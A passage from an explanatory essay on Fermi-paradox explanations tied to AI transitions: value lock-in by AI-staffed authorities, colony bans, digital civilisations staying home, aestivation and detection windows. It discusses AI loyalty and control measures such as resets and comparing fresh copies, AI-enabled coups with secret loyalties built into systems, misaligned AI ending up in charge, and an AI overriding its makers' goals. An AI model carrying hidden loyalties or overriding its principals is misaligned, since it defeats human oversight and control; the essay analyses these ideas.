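Suppose it records one rule as a single bit, a 0 or a 1, in n separate places. Each year every copy has a probability p of flipping, independently of the others. The authority then compares the copies, takes the majority value as correct and resets any copy that disagrees. It loses the rule only if more than half the copies flip in the same year, and nobody notices, because the vote treats the wrong value as the right one. The chance of this in any year is

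P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), added up over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. For three copies, this comes to 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The table uses a deliberately high value of 1 per cent for p.

| Copies | Chance that the vote goes wrong in a given year | Chance that it goes wrong at least once in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically certain |
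| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 29% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1.2% |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.04% |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the annual risk by a factor of about 30. A complete mind takes up far more than one bit, but protecting it takes only a few times as many copies of each. With 33 copies, the chance that even one of a quadrillion bits goes wrong within a million years is about 1 in 10,000. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

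The calculation depends on the copies failing independently. If a war or a shared software fault has a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the chance of losing the rule within a million years is at least 63 per cent, even with three million copies. Finnveden and colleagues would spread the copies around the Earth and eventually into space, which protects them from earthquakes and asteroids but not from an enemy who knows where they all are.

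### A workforce that stays loyal

Stored values have no effect unless somebody acts on them. Human institutions have to rely on people with ambitions of their own. An authority staffed by AI could avoid this if it solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has solved it yet, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only a relatively easy version. Human-level AI would be enough, so the authority wouldn't have to control anything much cleverer than a human. It would have no competitors, so it could spend more time and money on safety checks. The AI might also need to share the authority's goals only roughly. For example, an AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction can misjudge borderline cases as long as it stops the obvious ones.

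Loyal systems might still change their goals, because they have to keep learning about the world. Error correction protects stored data but can't control what a system concludes from new information. The authority could regularly reset its AIs to an earlier version that it had tested thoroughly. Before an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of that version, brief each one differently and compare their verdicts.

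These methods catch random changes but not systematic ones. If some argument would persuade every copy to abandon the founders' values, a vote among them won't help. A sufficiently cautious authority could forbid anyone to pursue that argument, or stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

### Defence against outsiders

An authority with uncontested military and economic power could build enough loyal AIs to outnumber people and use them to watch for threats, in principle assigning one to each person. Finnveden and colleagues report that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce the cost to $7 trillion a year. At the slowest past rate they cite,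 that would take about 26 years.

They think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough. The authority would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

They expect such an institution to be capable of lasting for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, under these conditions:

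- AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.
- The institution can build AIs that share its goals and continue to share them.
- A large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself.
- It does not meet an alien civilisation strong enough to defeat it.

They are most confident that an institution willing to halt all change could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

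They do not estimate how likely anyone is to build such an institution, but they point out that the odds rise with time. If a civilisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance each century of entering a state it can't leave, its chance of still being open to change after half a million years is below 1 per cent.

### Bad instructions, rivals and distance

Founders might specify their goals badly. They could tell their AIs to protect democracy without saying who gets a vote once people can copy minds. Error correction would preserve this flaw along with everything else. The future might be much worse as a result, but it would be just as permanent unless the flaw weakened the institution itself. For example, a ban on all new technology might keep the institution on Earth until the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

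A failure of alignment would be more serious, because the AIs would not enforce the founders' values at all. Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI systems would then end up in charge, but they leave open whether a world run by them could be stable.

Agreement among the world's powers is probably the hardest condition to meet. The same competition that supports Dick's Intelligence Principle makes states unwilling to give up power. Finnveden and colleagues consider disagreement a much bigger obstacle than cost. They suggest that rivals could jointly design AIs to act on a compromise, then give those AIs the weapons to enforce it. Neither side would have to trust the other to keep its word later, but each would have to make sure that the other had not secretly made the AIs loyal to its own side.

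Distance makes enforcement harder still, since signals to and from a colony can take decades. Finnveden and colleagues reply that each expedition could carry an exact copy of the original values and a procedure for settling differences if two branches met again. This deals with copying errors, but every new colony is another place where enforcement can fail. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking away in any century. A single colony would have a 99 per cent chance of staying loyal for a million years, but a billion colonies would produce about a thousand breakaways every century. Selection may then determine how settlers at the frontier behave, whatever the founders wanted, as Hanson (1998) argued in *Burning the cosmic commons*.

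### Lock-in and the silent sky

An astronomer who knew that a civilisation had locked in its values would still know very little about what to look for, because the same methods could preserve a commitment to settle every galaxy or to leave them all alone. Even the desire for stability could lead to either outcome, since an institution that fears escapees can either ban departures or settle all the space within reach before any escapees get there.

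Lock-in makes it easier to explain why a single civilisation stays quiet, because the civilisation has to choose to stay at home only once. Without lock-in, it could change its mind and start expanding at any time.

Lock-in could explain why we see no signs of other civilisations only if nearly all of them had the same reason not to expand. Each civilisation decides for itself whether to expand, and if even one did, we would see signs of it.

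### A ban on colonies

Hanson proposes such a reason in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*. He expects a strong world government to manage problems such as overpopulation, economic competition and changing values. Independent colonies would threaten these solutions. They could let their populations explode, adopt different values or outcompete industries at home, and they would lower the status of the central rulers. A government that couldn't control distant colonies might ban them. In Hanson's view, a single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo all the government's other successes.

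Some people already favour a ban of this kind. *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* argues that nobody should settle other planets until a world government exists and can manage the settlements. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* reaches a similar conclusion, because preventing disasters on a galactic scale may require a very demanding system of governance to be in place before anyone leaves. There are also intermediate options. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, takes seriously the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that expansion into space could lead to interplanetary war and totalitarian rule, but proposes a federation to reduce those risks.

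In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson argues that a stable, restrictive world government is the main part of the Great Filter still ahead of humanity. He considers three things that could prevent free settlement of the stars. A catastrophe could be so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half billion years that he estimates Earth can still support advanced life. Expeditions could leave but remain permanently under Earth's control. Or a world government could become so entrenched that nobody gets out. He thinks the entrenched government is the likeliest obstacle, because a catastrophe that final would be hard to bring about and permanent control of distant colonies would be even harder. Some governments may collapse, but he expects later civilisations to centralise again, including any that AIs dominate.

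He is less confident in another post on Overcoming Bias, where he concedes that such a lockdown is not very likely and that it is hard to imagine one lasting as long as the ability to travel between stars.

The ban would have to be almost perfect. If a thousand civilisations lie within view, and each must have less than a 0.3 per cent chance of expanding visibly over a billion years, the annual chance of failure for each can be only about three in a trillion. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, reach a similarly strict limit from a model of how loud civilisations arise and spread. Assuming that loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations must become loud for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever been active in our Galaxy.

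No human government comes close to this level of control. A reader of Hanson's post says that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, despite the world's strictest limits on emigration, and asks what sort of tyranny could reduce that number to zero for ever. AI guards would not take bribes, and a rocket is harder to hide than a person crossing a border. The methods that Finnveden and colleagues describe therefore make Hanson's ban far more plausible than it would be under human rulers. But their strongest evidence is about storage, where adding copies reduces errors exponentially. Nobody has shown that adding guards reduces escapes in the same way, and it may not, because an escapee can look for a weakness that all the guards share.

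A unified government could also silence its civilisation without a ban. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, Hanson argues that a central power can destroy everyone, deliberately or through bad reasoning, whereas in a divided world others take over when one power destroys itself. This is his tentative best guess about the largest future filter, so he has not settled on a single mechanism that makes world government dangerous.

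### Restraint without a ban

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* explains the silence without assuming any prohibition. Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that resource consumption on Earth can't grow exponentially for ever, because the planet has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate. Societies that try may collapse, as Haqq-Misra and Baum believe happened on Easter Island. Others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, grow slowly or not at all and are no less intelligent. If the same holds elsewhere, the silence rules out only civilisations that sustain exponential growth. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) concludes that on this view, any viable civilisation would tend to keep its economy in a steady state or move beyond growth.

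Exponential growth can be extremely slow and still fill the Galaxy. If the number of colonies doubled only once every ten million years, the 38 doublings needed to reach every star in the Milky Way would take 380 million years, less than 4 per cent of the Galaxy's age. Doubling that slowly means growing by about seven millionths of one per cent a year, which would hardly strain anyone's resources. Slow growth therefore cannot explain the silence, which requires colonies either to fail to found new ones or to die out about as fast as they appear.

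Wong and Bartlett propose a mechanism for collapse in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*. They borrow an equation for the growth of cities:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E) × N^β − (R/E) × N

Here N is the population, Y₀ sets the scale of the resources available, R is the resources needed to maintain one person and E is the resources needed to add one. The exponent β describes how resources and output rise with population. It is about 1.2 for some measures of modern cities, so a city twice as large produces more than twice as much.

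If β is above 1, a growing population would become infinite in a finite time. Since that is impossible, a society must either find an innovation that resets its growth or collapse. The interval between resets is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β − 1), where N is the population. At a β of 1.2, the population must grow 32-fold to halve the interval, but at a β of 2 it need only double. Wong and Bartlett think it plausible that β will rise as AI systems come to interact mainly with one another. In their model, if β is above 2, the future intervals add up to a finite total, so even a civilisation that always innovated in time would have a fixed limit on its lifespan.

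A civilisation can avoid this burnout through what they call a homeostatic awakening, in which it recognises the danger and puts stability and well-being ahead of growth. It must finish this change before the next missed deadline. Their examples of smaller awakenings are the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the moratorium on whaling. In each case people agreed to limit one specific harm, which is much easier than giving up growth.

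They acknowledge that the hypothesis has no evidence yet beyond the patterns of life on Earth. In *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, Jackson and Criado-Perez question whether data on cities can show what happens to a whole civilisation. They see the collapses of Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá as local reorganisations, because successor states reused much of what those cities had built. They also note that β varies, averaging only 0.87 for crimes in India, and that governments can learn from places that reached a crisis earlier. Their argument requires only a small chance of continued growth.

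Unlike Hanson's would-be colonists, people in an awakened civilisation stay at home willingly, which makes their restraint more attractive but also easier to reverse. Ivliev argues that even where most people reject expansion, a minority may still want to create a backup of life and knowledge. To make its restraint permanent, an awakened civilisation would have to police its dissenters, and would need much the same means of enforcement as Hanson's world government.

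### Possible routes on Earth

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power during humanity's AI transition even without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and support. As AI takes over those roles, people could gradually lose their influence over institutions and be unable to recover it.

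*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume AI keeps advancing while people lose power. But declining institutions might fail to supply the chips, electricity and skilled staff that AI still needs. Even if people did lose control, that wouldn't necessarily lock in values, because rivalry between AI-run institutions could keep changing those institutions' values indefinitely.

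A seizure of power would lead to lock-in more directly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that others then trusted, such as military robots. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes: subverting an existing army, building a private one, and using elected office to dismantle checks and balances.

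If this analysis is right, the technology that makes a coup easier would also help the new rulers stay in power, since they would no longer depend on supporters who might desert them. But a coup in one country falls far short of the worldwide dominance that Finnveden and colleagues require, and other countries would have strong reasons to resist.

None of this work includes an observed case of lasting lock-in. Nobody has yet seen AI keep a regime in power for even ten years, and doing so would be weak evidence that the regime could last much longer. If a regime went a decade without a successful challenge, that would rule out only an annual risk of overthrow above about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To be likely to last a million years, a regime would need an annual risk below one in a million.

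## The view that civilisations become digital and stay at home

A civilisation could stay at home without banning colonies if nearly everyone in it preferred to stay. Several writers think digital life could produce that preference. The inhabitants could build new worlds in software instead of travelling to real ones, and they would have some physical reasons to keep their computers cold and close together. If most AI transitions ended this way, we could find no signs of other civilisations even if many were alive.

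### Copying minds or replacing them

A civilisation could become postbiological through mind emulation, the copying of brains into computers. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to identify its cells and connections, turn the scan into a working model, and run the model with a simulated or robotic body. If this succeeded, the copy would remember the original's life and want much the same things. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be the same person.

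The other way is replacement by AI, which requires no scan. It could happen through violence, as Garrett fears, or through humans slowly losing influence, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Rees and Livio write in Scientific American that they would welcome conscious successors, but a world run by machines without any inner life seems bleak to them.

A copied mind inherits the curiosity, rivalry and attachment to offspring that evolution gave its original, while an AI's goals depend on how its makers built and trained it. So any argument that designed minds would lack the urge to expand applies to civilisations replaced by AI, but not to those that copy their own minds into computers.

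On Earth, emulation is far behind AI. Biologists published the wiring diagram of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A team led from the Janelia Research Campus followed in 2025 with one for a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The largest mammalian project, MICrONS, reported in April 2025 on a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of that sample. MICrONS collected 1.6 petabytes of data, so mapping a human brain the same way would produce about two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

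A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how a brain works. It shows which cells connect, but much less about how strongly they affect one another, which chemical signals alter their behaviour, or how the connections change with learning. The MICrONS team partly dealt with this by recording tens of thousands of neurons while the mouse watched videos, before slicing up the tissue, but nobody can do that for a whole human brain.

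Simple models can still make surprisingly good predictions. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's brain from its wiring, treating all the neurons as nearly identical units, and correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding. But the simulation covers a few behaviours of one insect, and the roundworm still has no complete emulation four decades after its wiring diagram appeared. Replacement therefore looks closer than emulation for humanity, although advanced AI might then speed up work on emulation.

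### Signal delay

Nothing travels faster than light, so a mind spread over a large volume has to wait for its own signals. The faster the mind thinks, the more this wait matters. The table shows how long a one-way signal takes, and how long that would seem to a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human.

| Distance | Travel time of light | Felt delay for the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| One metre | 3 billionths of a second | 3 thousandths of a second |
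| Across the Earth | 0.04 seconds | 12 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |
| Earth to the Sun | 8.3 minutes | 16 years |
| The Sun to the nearest other star | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |

A fast mind that wants to act as a unit should therefore be small. It might also have little use for a colony whose replies take millions of subjective years to arrive. Ćirković explored this kind of preference in a 2008 paper, *Against the Empire*. According to *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?*, he contrasted an "Empire-State" model, in which civilisations expand, with a "City-State" model, in which they improve what they already have.

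Signal delay limits the size of a single mind, but not the number of minds. Millions of compact computers could each think quickly around a different star and exchange messages only rarely, as people in different countries did when letters travelled by sailing ship. Delay therefore makes a united interstellar civilisation unlikely, but it is a much weaker reason for not settling other stars.

### The cost of erasing a bit

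Computers also have to get rid of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Before erasure a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so the memory has become more orderly. The laws of thermodynamics require at least as much disorder to appear somewhere else, normally as heat. The minimum heat for each erased bit is

E = kT ln 2

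where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this gives 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, it gives 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the same energy pays for a hundred times as many erasures.

The computer has to be somewhere cold to make this saving, because refrigeration would cancel it. If a computer at 3 K sits in surroundings at 300 K, even an ideal refrigerator uses 99 joules of work for every joule of heat it pumps out, which brings the total energy needed for each bit back to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

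Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and today's chips use at least thousands of times more energy than that minimum. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can, in principle, avoid most erasures by running its intermediate steps backwards. It would still have to erase the record of any random errors it corrected. For a very efficient civilisation, error correction might be the main unavoidable use of energy.

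Cold computers have a serious disadvantage, because cold surfaces radiate very little heat. The table shows how large a sphere would have to be to radiate the Sun's entire output at different temperatures. It allows for the 2.7 K background radiation that fills space and warms the sphere.

| Temperature | Minimum energy per erased bit | Radius of the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun |
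| 30 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²² joules | 170 times that distance |
| 3 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules | 30,000 times that distance, or about half a light year |

At 3 K, a signal would take about a year to cross the sphere, compared with half an hour at 300 K. The two physical reasons for staying compact therefore conflict. For a radiator of fixed size, a tenfold fall in temperature cuts the heat it can shed by a factor of 10,000 and the energy needed for each erasure by a factor of ten, so the civilisation can make only a thousandth as many erasures per second. Running cold suits a civilisation that is short of energy but has plenty of room and time, while one that needs to compute quickly should run hot.

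### Migration to the outer Galaxy

Ćirković and Bradbury (2005), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, apply the thermodynamic argument to the whole Milky Way. They build on Dick's Intelligence Principle and assume that advanced civilisations come to care most about processing information. Because the Galaxy gets colder towards its edge, they expect such civilisations to migrate outwards as their computing improves. But the heavy elements needed to build hardware also become scarcer towards the edge, which limits how far out a civilisation can move.

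Under this proposal, the best targets for astronomers would be in the outer disk of the Galaxy. Radio searches have often favoured planets like Earth around stars like the Sun, but the oldest civilisations would have left such places long ago.

Moving to the edge of the Galaxy seems to save too little energy to justify the journey. A black object in interstellar space near the Sun, warmed only by starlight, glowing dust and background radiation, would settle at about 4 K. Without refrigeration, it could not cool below 2.7 K anywhere in the Galaxy, so the move could reduce the energy needed to erase a bit by a third at most. A civilisation could get most of the benefit much closer to home, because at a thousand times Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight alone would warm a black object to only about 9 K.

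If each computation took a third less energy, a civilisation could do about 50 per cent more computation with the same supply. Taking over a second star like the first would allow 100 per cent more. If a civilisation would travel 20,000 light years for the smaller gain, we need to explain why it would ignore the larger one available from a nearby star. Safety might be part of the explanation, since the outskirts of the Galaxy have fewer exploding stars. But a civilisation that can move its whole society across the Galaxy can also leave settlements along the way.

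### The transcension hypothesis

In *The transcension hypothesis*, the futurist John Smart (2012) expects civilisations to turn inwards instead. He thinks the most advanced systems use less and less space, time, energy and matter for each unit of computation. A civilisation that follows this trend would live in ever denser hardware and end up in something like a black hole. Ivliev describes the hypothesis as replacing expansion across space with computation.

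Smart compares this process to the development of an embryo, which reliably passes through certain stages despite random differences in detail. He regards a civilisation that kept expanding through ordinary space as a developmental failure, and he expects such failures to be very rare. He thinks black holes might attract intelligent beings partly because time passes more slowly close to one. Those who lived there could reach the far future sooner by their own clocks, and perhaps meet other civilisations whose black holes eventually merge with theirs. He also suggests that advanced civilisations would avoid sending messages to younger ones, because outside advice would make them all develop in the same way.

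The hypothesis makes two predictions that astronomers could test. Radio leakage and other signs of a young civilisation should always stop soon after it becomes postbiological. And because the inner part of the Galaxy's habitable region has generally had longer to produce civilisations, signs of life should be rarer on planets there than farther out.

Both tests would be hard to interpret. Signals would also stop if AI destroyed the civilisation, or if its members switched to cables. Living planets may be rarer towards the centre because supernovae are more common there. Clear evidence of an old civilisation spread over many stars would count strongly against Smart's hypothesis, but a silent sky fits both his hypothesis and most of its rivals.

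The physics is even less certain. An object with the mass of the Earth would have to shrink to under two centimetres across to become a black hole, and nobody knows how to build a computer nearly that dense. Nothing that happened inside the black hole could affect the outside, so its inhabitants couldn't repair their defences or collect more material. Time also passes more slowly just outside a black hole, so a computer there would do less computation for each year that passes elsewhere.

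Smart starts from a real trend, but it concerns efficiency rather than total size. Computer parts have shrunk for decades while people have built more and more hardware. A civilisation could follow both trends by building denser machines around every star it can reach.

### Sleeping until the universe cools

A civilisation could also find colder surroundings by waiting, because the background radiation cools as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) based their aestivation hypothesis on this fact in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. Animals that aestivate stay dormant through a hot season. Similarly, a civilisation might store its energy now and do its computing in the far future.

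Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, and the temperature of empty space should eventually settle at around 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. But once dark energy dominates the expansion, the universe takes about 40 billion years to cool by a factor of ten, so cooling by a factor of 10³⁰ would take over a trillion years.

A civilisation's purpose hardly matters as long as it depends on computation. For example, a civilisation that wants to create as many happy simulated minds as possible, or to store knowledge, would seem to achieve more by waiting. The main attraction of the hypothesis is therefore that it requires far less agreement about values than most explanations that rely on what aliens want.

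A civilisation that planned to use its resources in a trillion years would still have a strong reason to leave home and collect them early, before rivals did and before cosmic expansion carried other galaxies out of reach. It would also need machines to stop younger civilisations from using those resources, and perhaps to prevent natural losses such as gas escaping from galaxies. Some of the machines' work could be visible even if most of the society were asleep.

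Bennett, Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel (2019) replied that waiting brings no such gain. A computer needs somewhere to put its disorder, and a civilisation can use the huge amounts of matter in today's universe that are far from maximum disorder. The aestivation argument assumes that the background radiation is the only place available.

Suppose a civilisation has a large memory in which every bit is known to be 0. Whenever its computer has an unwanted random bit, it can swap that bit for one of the zeros. Each swap removes one bit of error and uses up one clean bit, whether the background temperature is 3 K or 10⁻³⁰ K. Gas, stars and other matter that has not reached maximum disorder can also serve as clean bits, though using them would be much harder in practice.

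Bennett and colleagues accept that the background may be the only place left for disorder in the distant future. But they argue that a civilisation that starts today doesn't have to wait for that era, and gains no extra erasures from its clean bits by waiting. If they are right, waiting wastes a lot of energy. In a single year the Sun gives off enough for 4 × 10⁵⁶ erasures at 3 K, and almost all of it leaves the Solar System unused. A civilisation that values computation would then lose its main reason to sleep, and would have a reason to start capturing starlight at once.

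### Motives without evolution or prestige

The remaining arguments for staying at home are about motives. Rees and Livio argue in Scientific American that people imagine aggressive, expanding aliens because natural selection favours competitors. Machines designed by other machines would not evolve this way, so they need not want to expand. They might live quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years. They might still leave their planet, since electronic minds don't need air or water and may prefer zero gravity for large construction projects. "Home" could therefore mean deep space around the original star.

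This shows that a quiet machine civilisation is possible, but explaining the silence requires almost all civilisations to be quiet. Rees and Livio also conclude that humans will be unable to understand the motives of such machines, which makes it hard to be confident that those motives keep them at home. Their freedom from natural selection may not last either, because selection begins again if AI systems copy themselves with small differences and some versions make more copies than others.

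*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. This is a good objection if the AI took over violently, but it is much weaker if the makers handed over power willingly or slowly died out, because the AI would not have needed to be aggressive.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from the rationality of AI. His article, whose title translates as *AI rationality as an explanation of the Fermi paradox*, appeared in May 2026 in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. According to Ivliev, Popov expects civilisations to become too complex for their members to steer, so they give AI a growing part in their most important decisions. The AI then evaluates the purpose of each large project, and it rejects settling the Galaxy if the main reasons for doing so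 are prestige and romance.

Ivliev finds an early version of this idea in a 1988 chapter by Rudolf Albrecht. Albrecht thought technological knowledge was growing beyond what any individual could understand or control, and that people might become passengers in the systems they had built to conquer space. He also expected the technology needed for expansion to change people's reasons for expanding, so that the expansion would not simply repeat the history of the American frontier.

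Popov's argument fits some of human history. The Apollo programme was largely a contest for prestige, and the United States stopped sending people to the Moon once it had won. An adviser that cared only about scientific results per dollar might have recommended robots from the start.

But rationality concerns how well an agent pursues its goals, and prestige can be one of those goals. An AI that faithfully served a glory-seeking species would look for the most impressive project it could carry out. Popov must therefore assume that the AI would change what its makers want, or persuade them that they never really wanted prestige. He must also assume that prestige and romance are the only strong motives for leaving, and Ivliev answers that a rational AI would still want backups elsewhere.

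*Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* describes a 2022 preprint by the mathematician Daniel Vallstrom, who argues that moral behaviour evolves because it solves problems of cooperation. AI systems that evolve in a broad sense would face the same pressure and learn to trade, collaborate and share. Extra resources also bring diminishing benefits, so a society that already has plenty may see no reason to take over an entire galaxy.

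Vallstrom adds three reasons to doubt that evolution favours endless rapid growth:

- Beings that live on a surface can't multiply exponentially for long, because those in the middle run out of room and only those at the edge can spread.
- Very fast reproduction can be harmful when numbers outstrip resources.
- Culture can reduce growth. He notes that the number of human births each year peaked in 2012 and that projections show the population shrinking within a few generations.

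Each point shows that growth may be slower than exponential, but even a slowly advancing frontier has had time to cross the Galaxy, whether or not those behind it reproduce. Falling birth rates are also a doubtful guide to how machines would multiply, since machines can copy themselves without bearing or raising children.

Diminishing returns are more promising, but much depends on how quickly they set in. Suppose each doubling of resources adds the same benefit as the last, as is commonly assumed for income. Expanding from one star to the whole Milky Way takes 38 doublings, so it would be worth 38 times as much as adding a second star. That is a small gain for 250 billion stars, but self-replicating probes would require very few resources to achieve it. The incentive to expand would disappear only if extra resources brought no further benefit, or too little to justify launching the probes.

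The appeal to cooperation also does not cover uninhabited star systems. It gives an AI reasons to deal fairly with neighbours it can help or harm, but an uninhabited system has nobody to cooperate with. Restraint there would have to come from concern for wilderness or for civilisations that have not evolved yet.

Vallstrom does suggest evidence that astronomers could look for. Super-AIs worried about the eventual death of the universe might gather galaxies into larger clusters and influence star formation to reduce waste. Astronomers could then find more useful-looking clusters nearby than they expect, but not at very great distances, where they see the universe as it was when it was young. This is hard to reconcile with his explanation of the silence, because a society that rearranges galaxies has expanded a very long way, even if for unselfish reasons.

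### Whether a digital civilisation would stay put

A digital civilisation could support an extraordinary number of inhabitants without leaving its star, so ordinary overcrowding would not drive its first settlers to another one. If each mind erased 10¹⁸ bits a second, an arbitrary but generous figure, and its hardware reached Landauer's limit at 300 K, it would need about three thousandths of a watt. The Sun's output could run roughly 10²⁹ such minds.

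Yet digital populations can grow very fast. If every mind copied itself once a day and the hardware could keep up, a single mind would have 10²⁹ descendants in just over three months. Hardware would run out long before that, so the civilisation would have to limit copying, and anyone who found the limit too strict would have a reason to leave. Such departures are more likely from a society of emulated minds than from one run by a single AI, because the emulated minds would include people with ordinary ambitions and a wish for descendants.

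Whether a civilisation stays at home also depends on what it wants from computation. One that values the speed and unity of its own thinking would gain little from a distant star, while one that wants as much thought or happiness as possible to exist would gain a great deal. The migration, transcension and aestivation hypotheses all assume that civilisations strongly want to get more out of each unit of energy. Only the transcension hypothesis gives a reason why they would not also use more energy, and that reason depends on the least certain physics of the three.

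Even a civilisation with no interest in growth has to think about safety. If it keeps everything in one place, and that place has a one-in-a-billion chance of being completely destroyed each year, the civilisation has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years. During a sleep of a trillion years, it should expect about a thousand such disasters. A postbiological civilisation has more to lose than a biological one, because it might otherwise last indefinitely.

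A digital civilisation would need very little of its energy to send backups of itself elsewhere. Ivliev calculates that a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy. That is about as much energy as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre in nine hours at Earth's distance from the Sun. Braking and inefficient engines would raise the energy needed several times over, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the supply for a civilisation that uses much of its star's output. In Ivliev's view, keeping everything at home makes sense only if the risk of disaster there is zero or if the civilisation doesn't care about its long-term survival.

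A digital civilisation could protect itself against most local disasters by keeping an archive at each of ten nearby stars, and the archives could stay dormant until needed. The first backup removes most of the danger, and each later one removes less. A long-lived digital civilisation is therefore unlikely to stay entirely at home, but safety doesn't explain why it would settle a million stars.

The outposts would still create a new risk for a society that wanted to stay small. Each would need enough intelligence and industry to repair itself for millions of years, and could use them to build more outposts if its goals changed. A single such change in one civilisation might be enough to start a wave of expansion across the Galaxy. A digital civilisation could reduce this risk by locking in the outposts' goals or making them unable to copy themselves, but outposts that can't replace their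 own parts would eventually wear out.

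## The view that advanced civilisations survive but cannot be detected

A civilisation that survives its AI transition might keep advancing, or even spread between stars, without human instruments detecting it. If this were the usual outcome, the Galaxy could contain many old civilisations and still look empty to us.

### Sagan's communication horizon

The astronomer Carl Sagan set out the idea in *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973). He argued that civilisations well ahead of humanity will use technologies and laws of nature that humans have not discovered, and will probably have little interest in talking to us. He supposed that this "communication horizon" lies about a thousand years in our future. Using earlier rough estimates, he concluded that we could contact only about one in 10,000 of the Galaxy's technical civilisations, and that the nearest of these would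 be some 10,000 light-years away. (The fraction would be right if civilisations lasted ten million years on average and we could detect them only during the first thousand.)

*The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes Sagan's comparison of humanity to people in the valleys of New Guinea who communicate by runner or drum, unaware of the radio traffic passing through them. The comparison shows how we could miss a busy communication network, but we might still see a civilisation's industry, just as someone without a radio can see an aeroplane overhead.

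Sagan still saw a point in searching. He suggested that a very small fraction of advanced societies might use "antique communication modes" to reach newcomers, and that astronomers could look for them in nearby galaxies.

Later writers developed the idea without relying on AI. *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* describes a communication window that opens when a civilisation acquires the necessary technology and closes when it dies out or advances too far. *Impact of technological synchronicity on prospects for CETI* (2011) adds that civilisations probably remain able to use radio for much longer than they use it. If so, an advanced civilisation could still contact us by radio, so its advancement would explain its silence only if it also had no interest in contacting us.

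### Garrett's detection window

Sagan put his horizon at a fixed date in the future. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, published in September 2025, Garrett instead linked it to the pace of technological progress, which he expects AI to increase. He represents a civilisation's technology by a single number, K, that grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ × exp(αt)

Here K₀ is the starting level, t is the time in years and α is the growth rate. Human instruments can detect the civilisation only while K is between two limits. Below Kmin its technology is too weak to notice from another star, and above Kmax it relies on physics or means of communication that humans don't know. The civilisation reaches these limits at

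t₁ = ln(Kmin/K₀) / α and t₂ = ln(Kmax/K₀) / α

The visible period, τ, is the difference between the two times, and K₀ cancels out:

τ = ln(Kmax/Kmin) / α

Since α equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time, τ is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between Kmin and Kmax. Garrett assumes that K rises a millionfold between these limits, which takes about 20 doublings.

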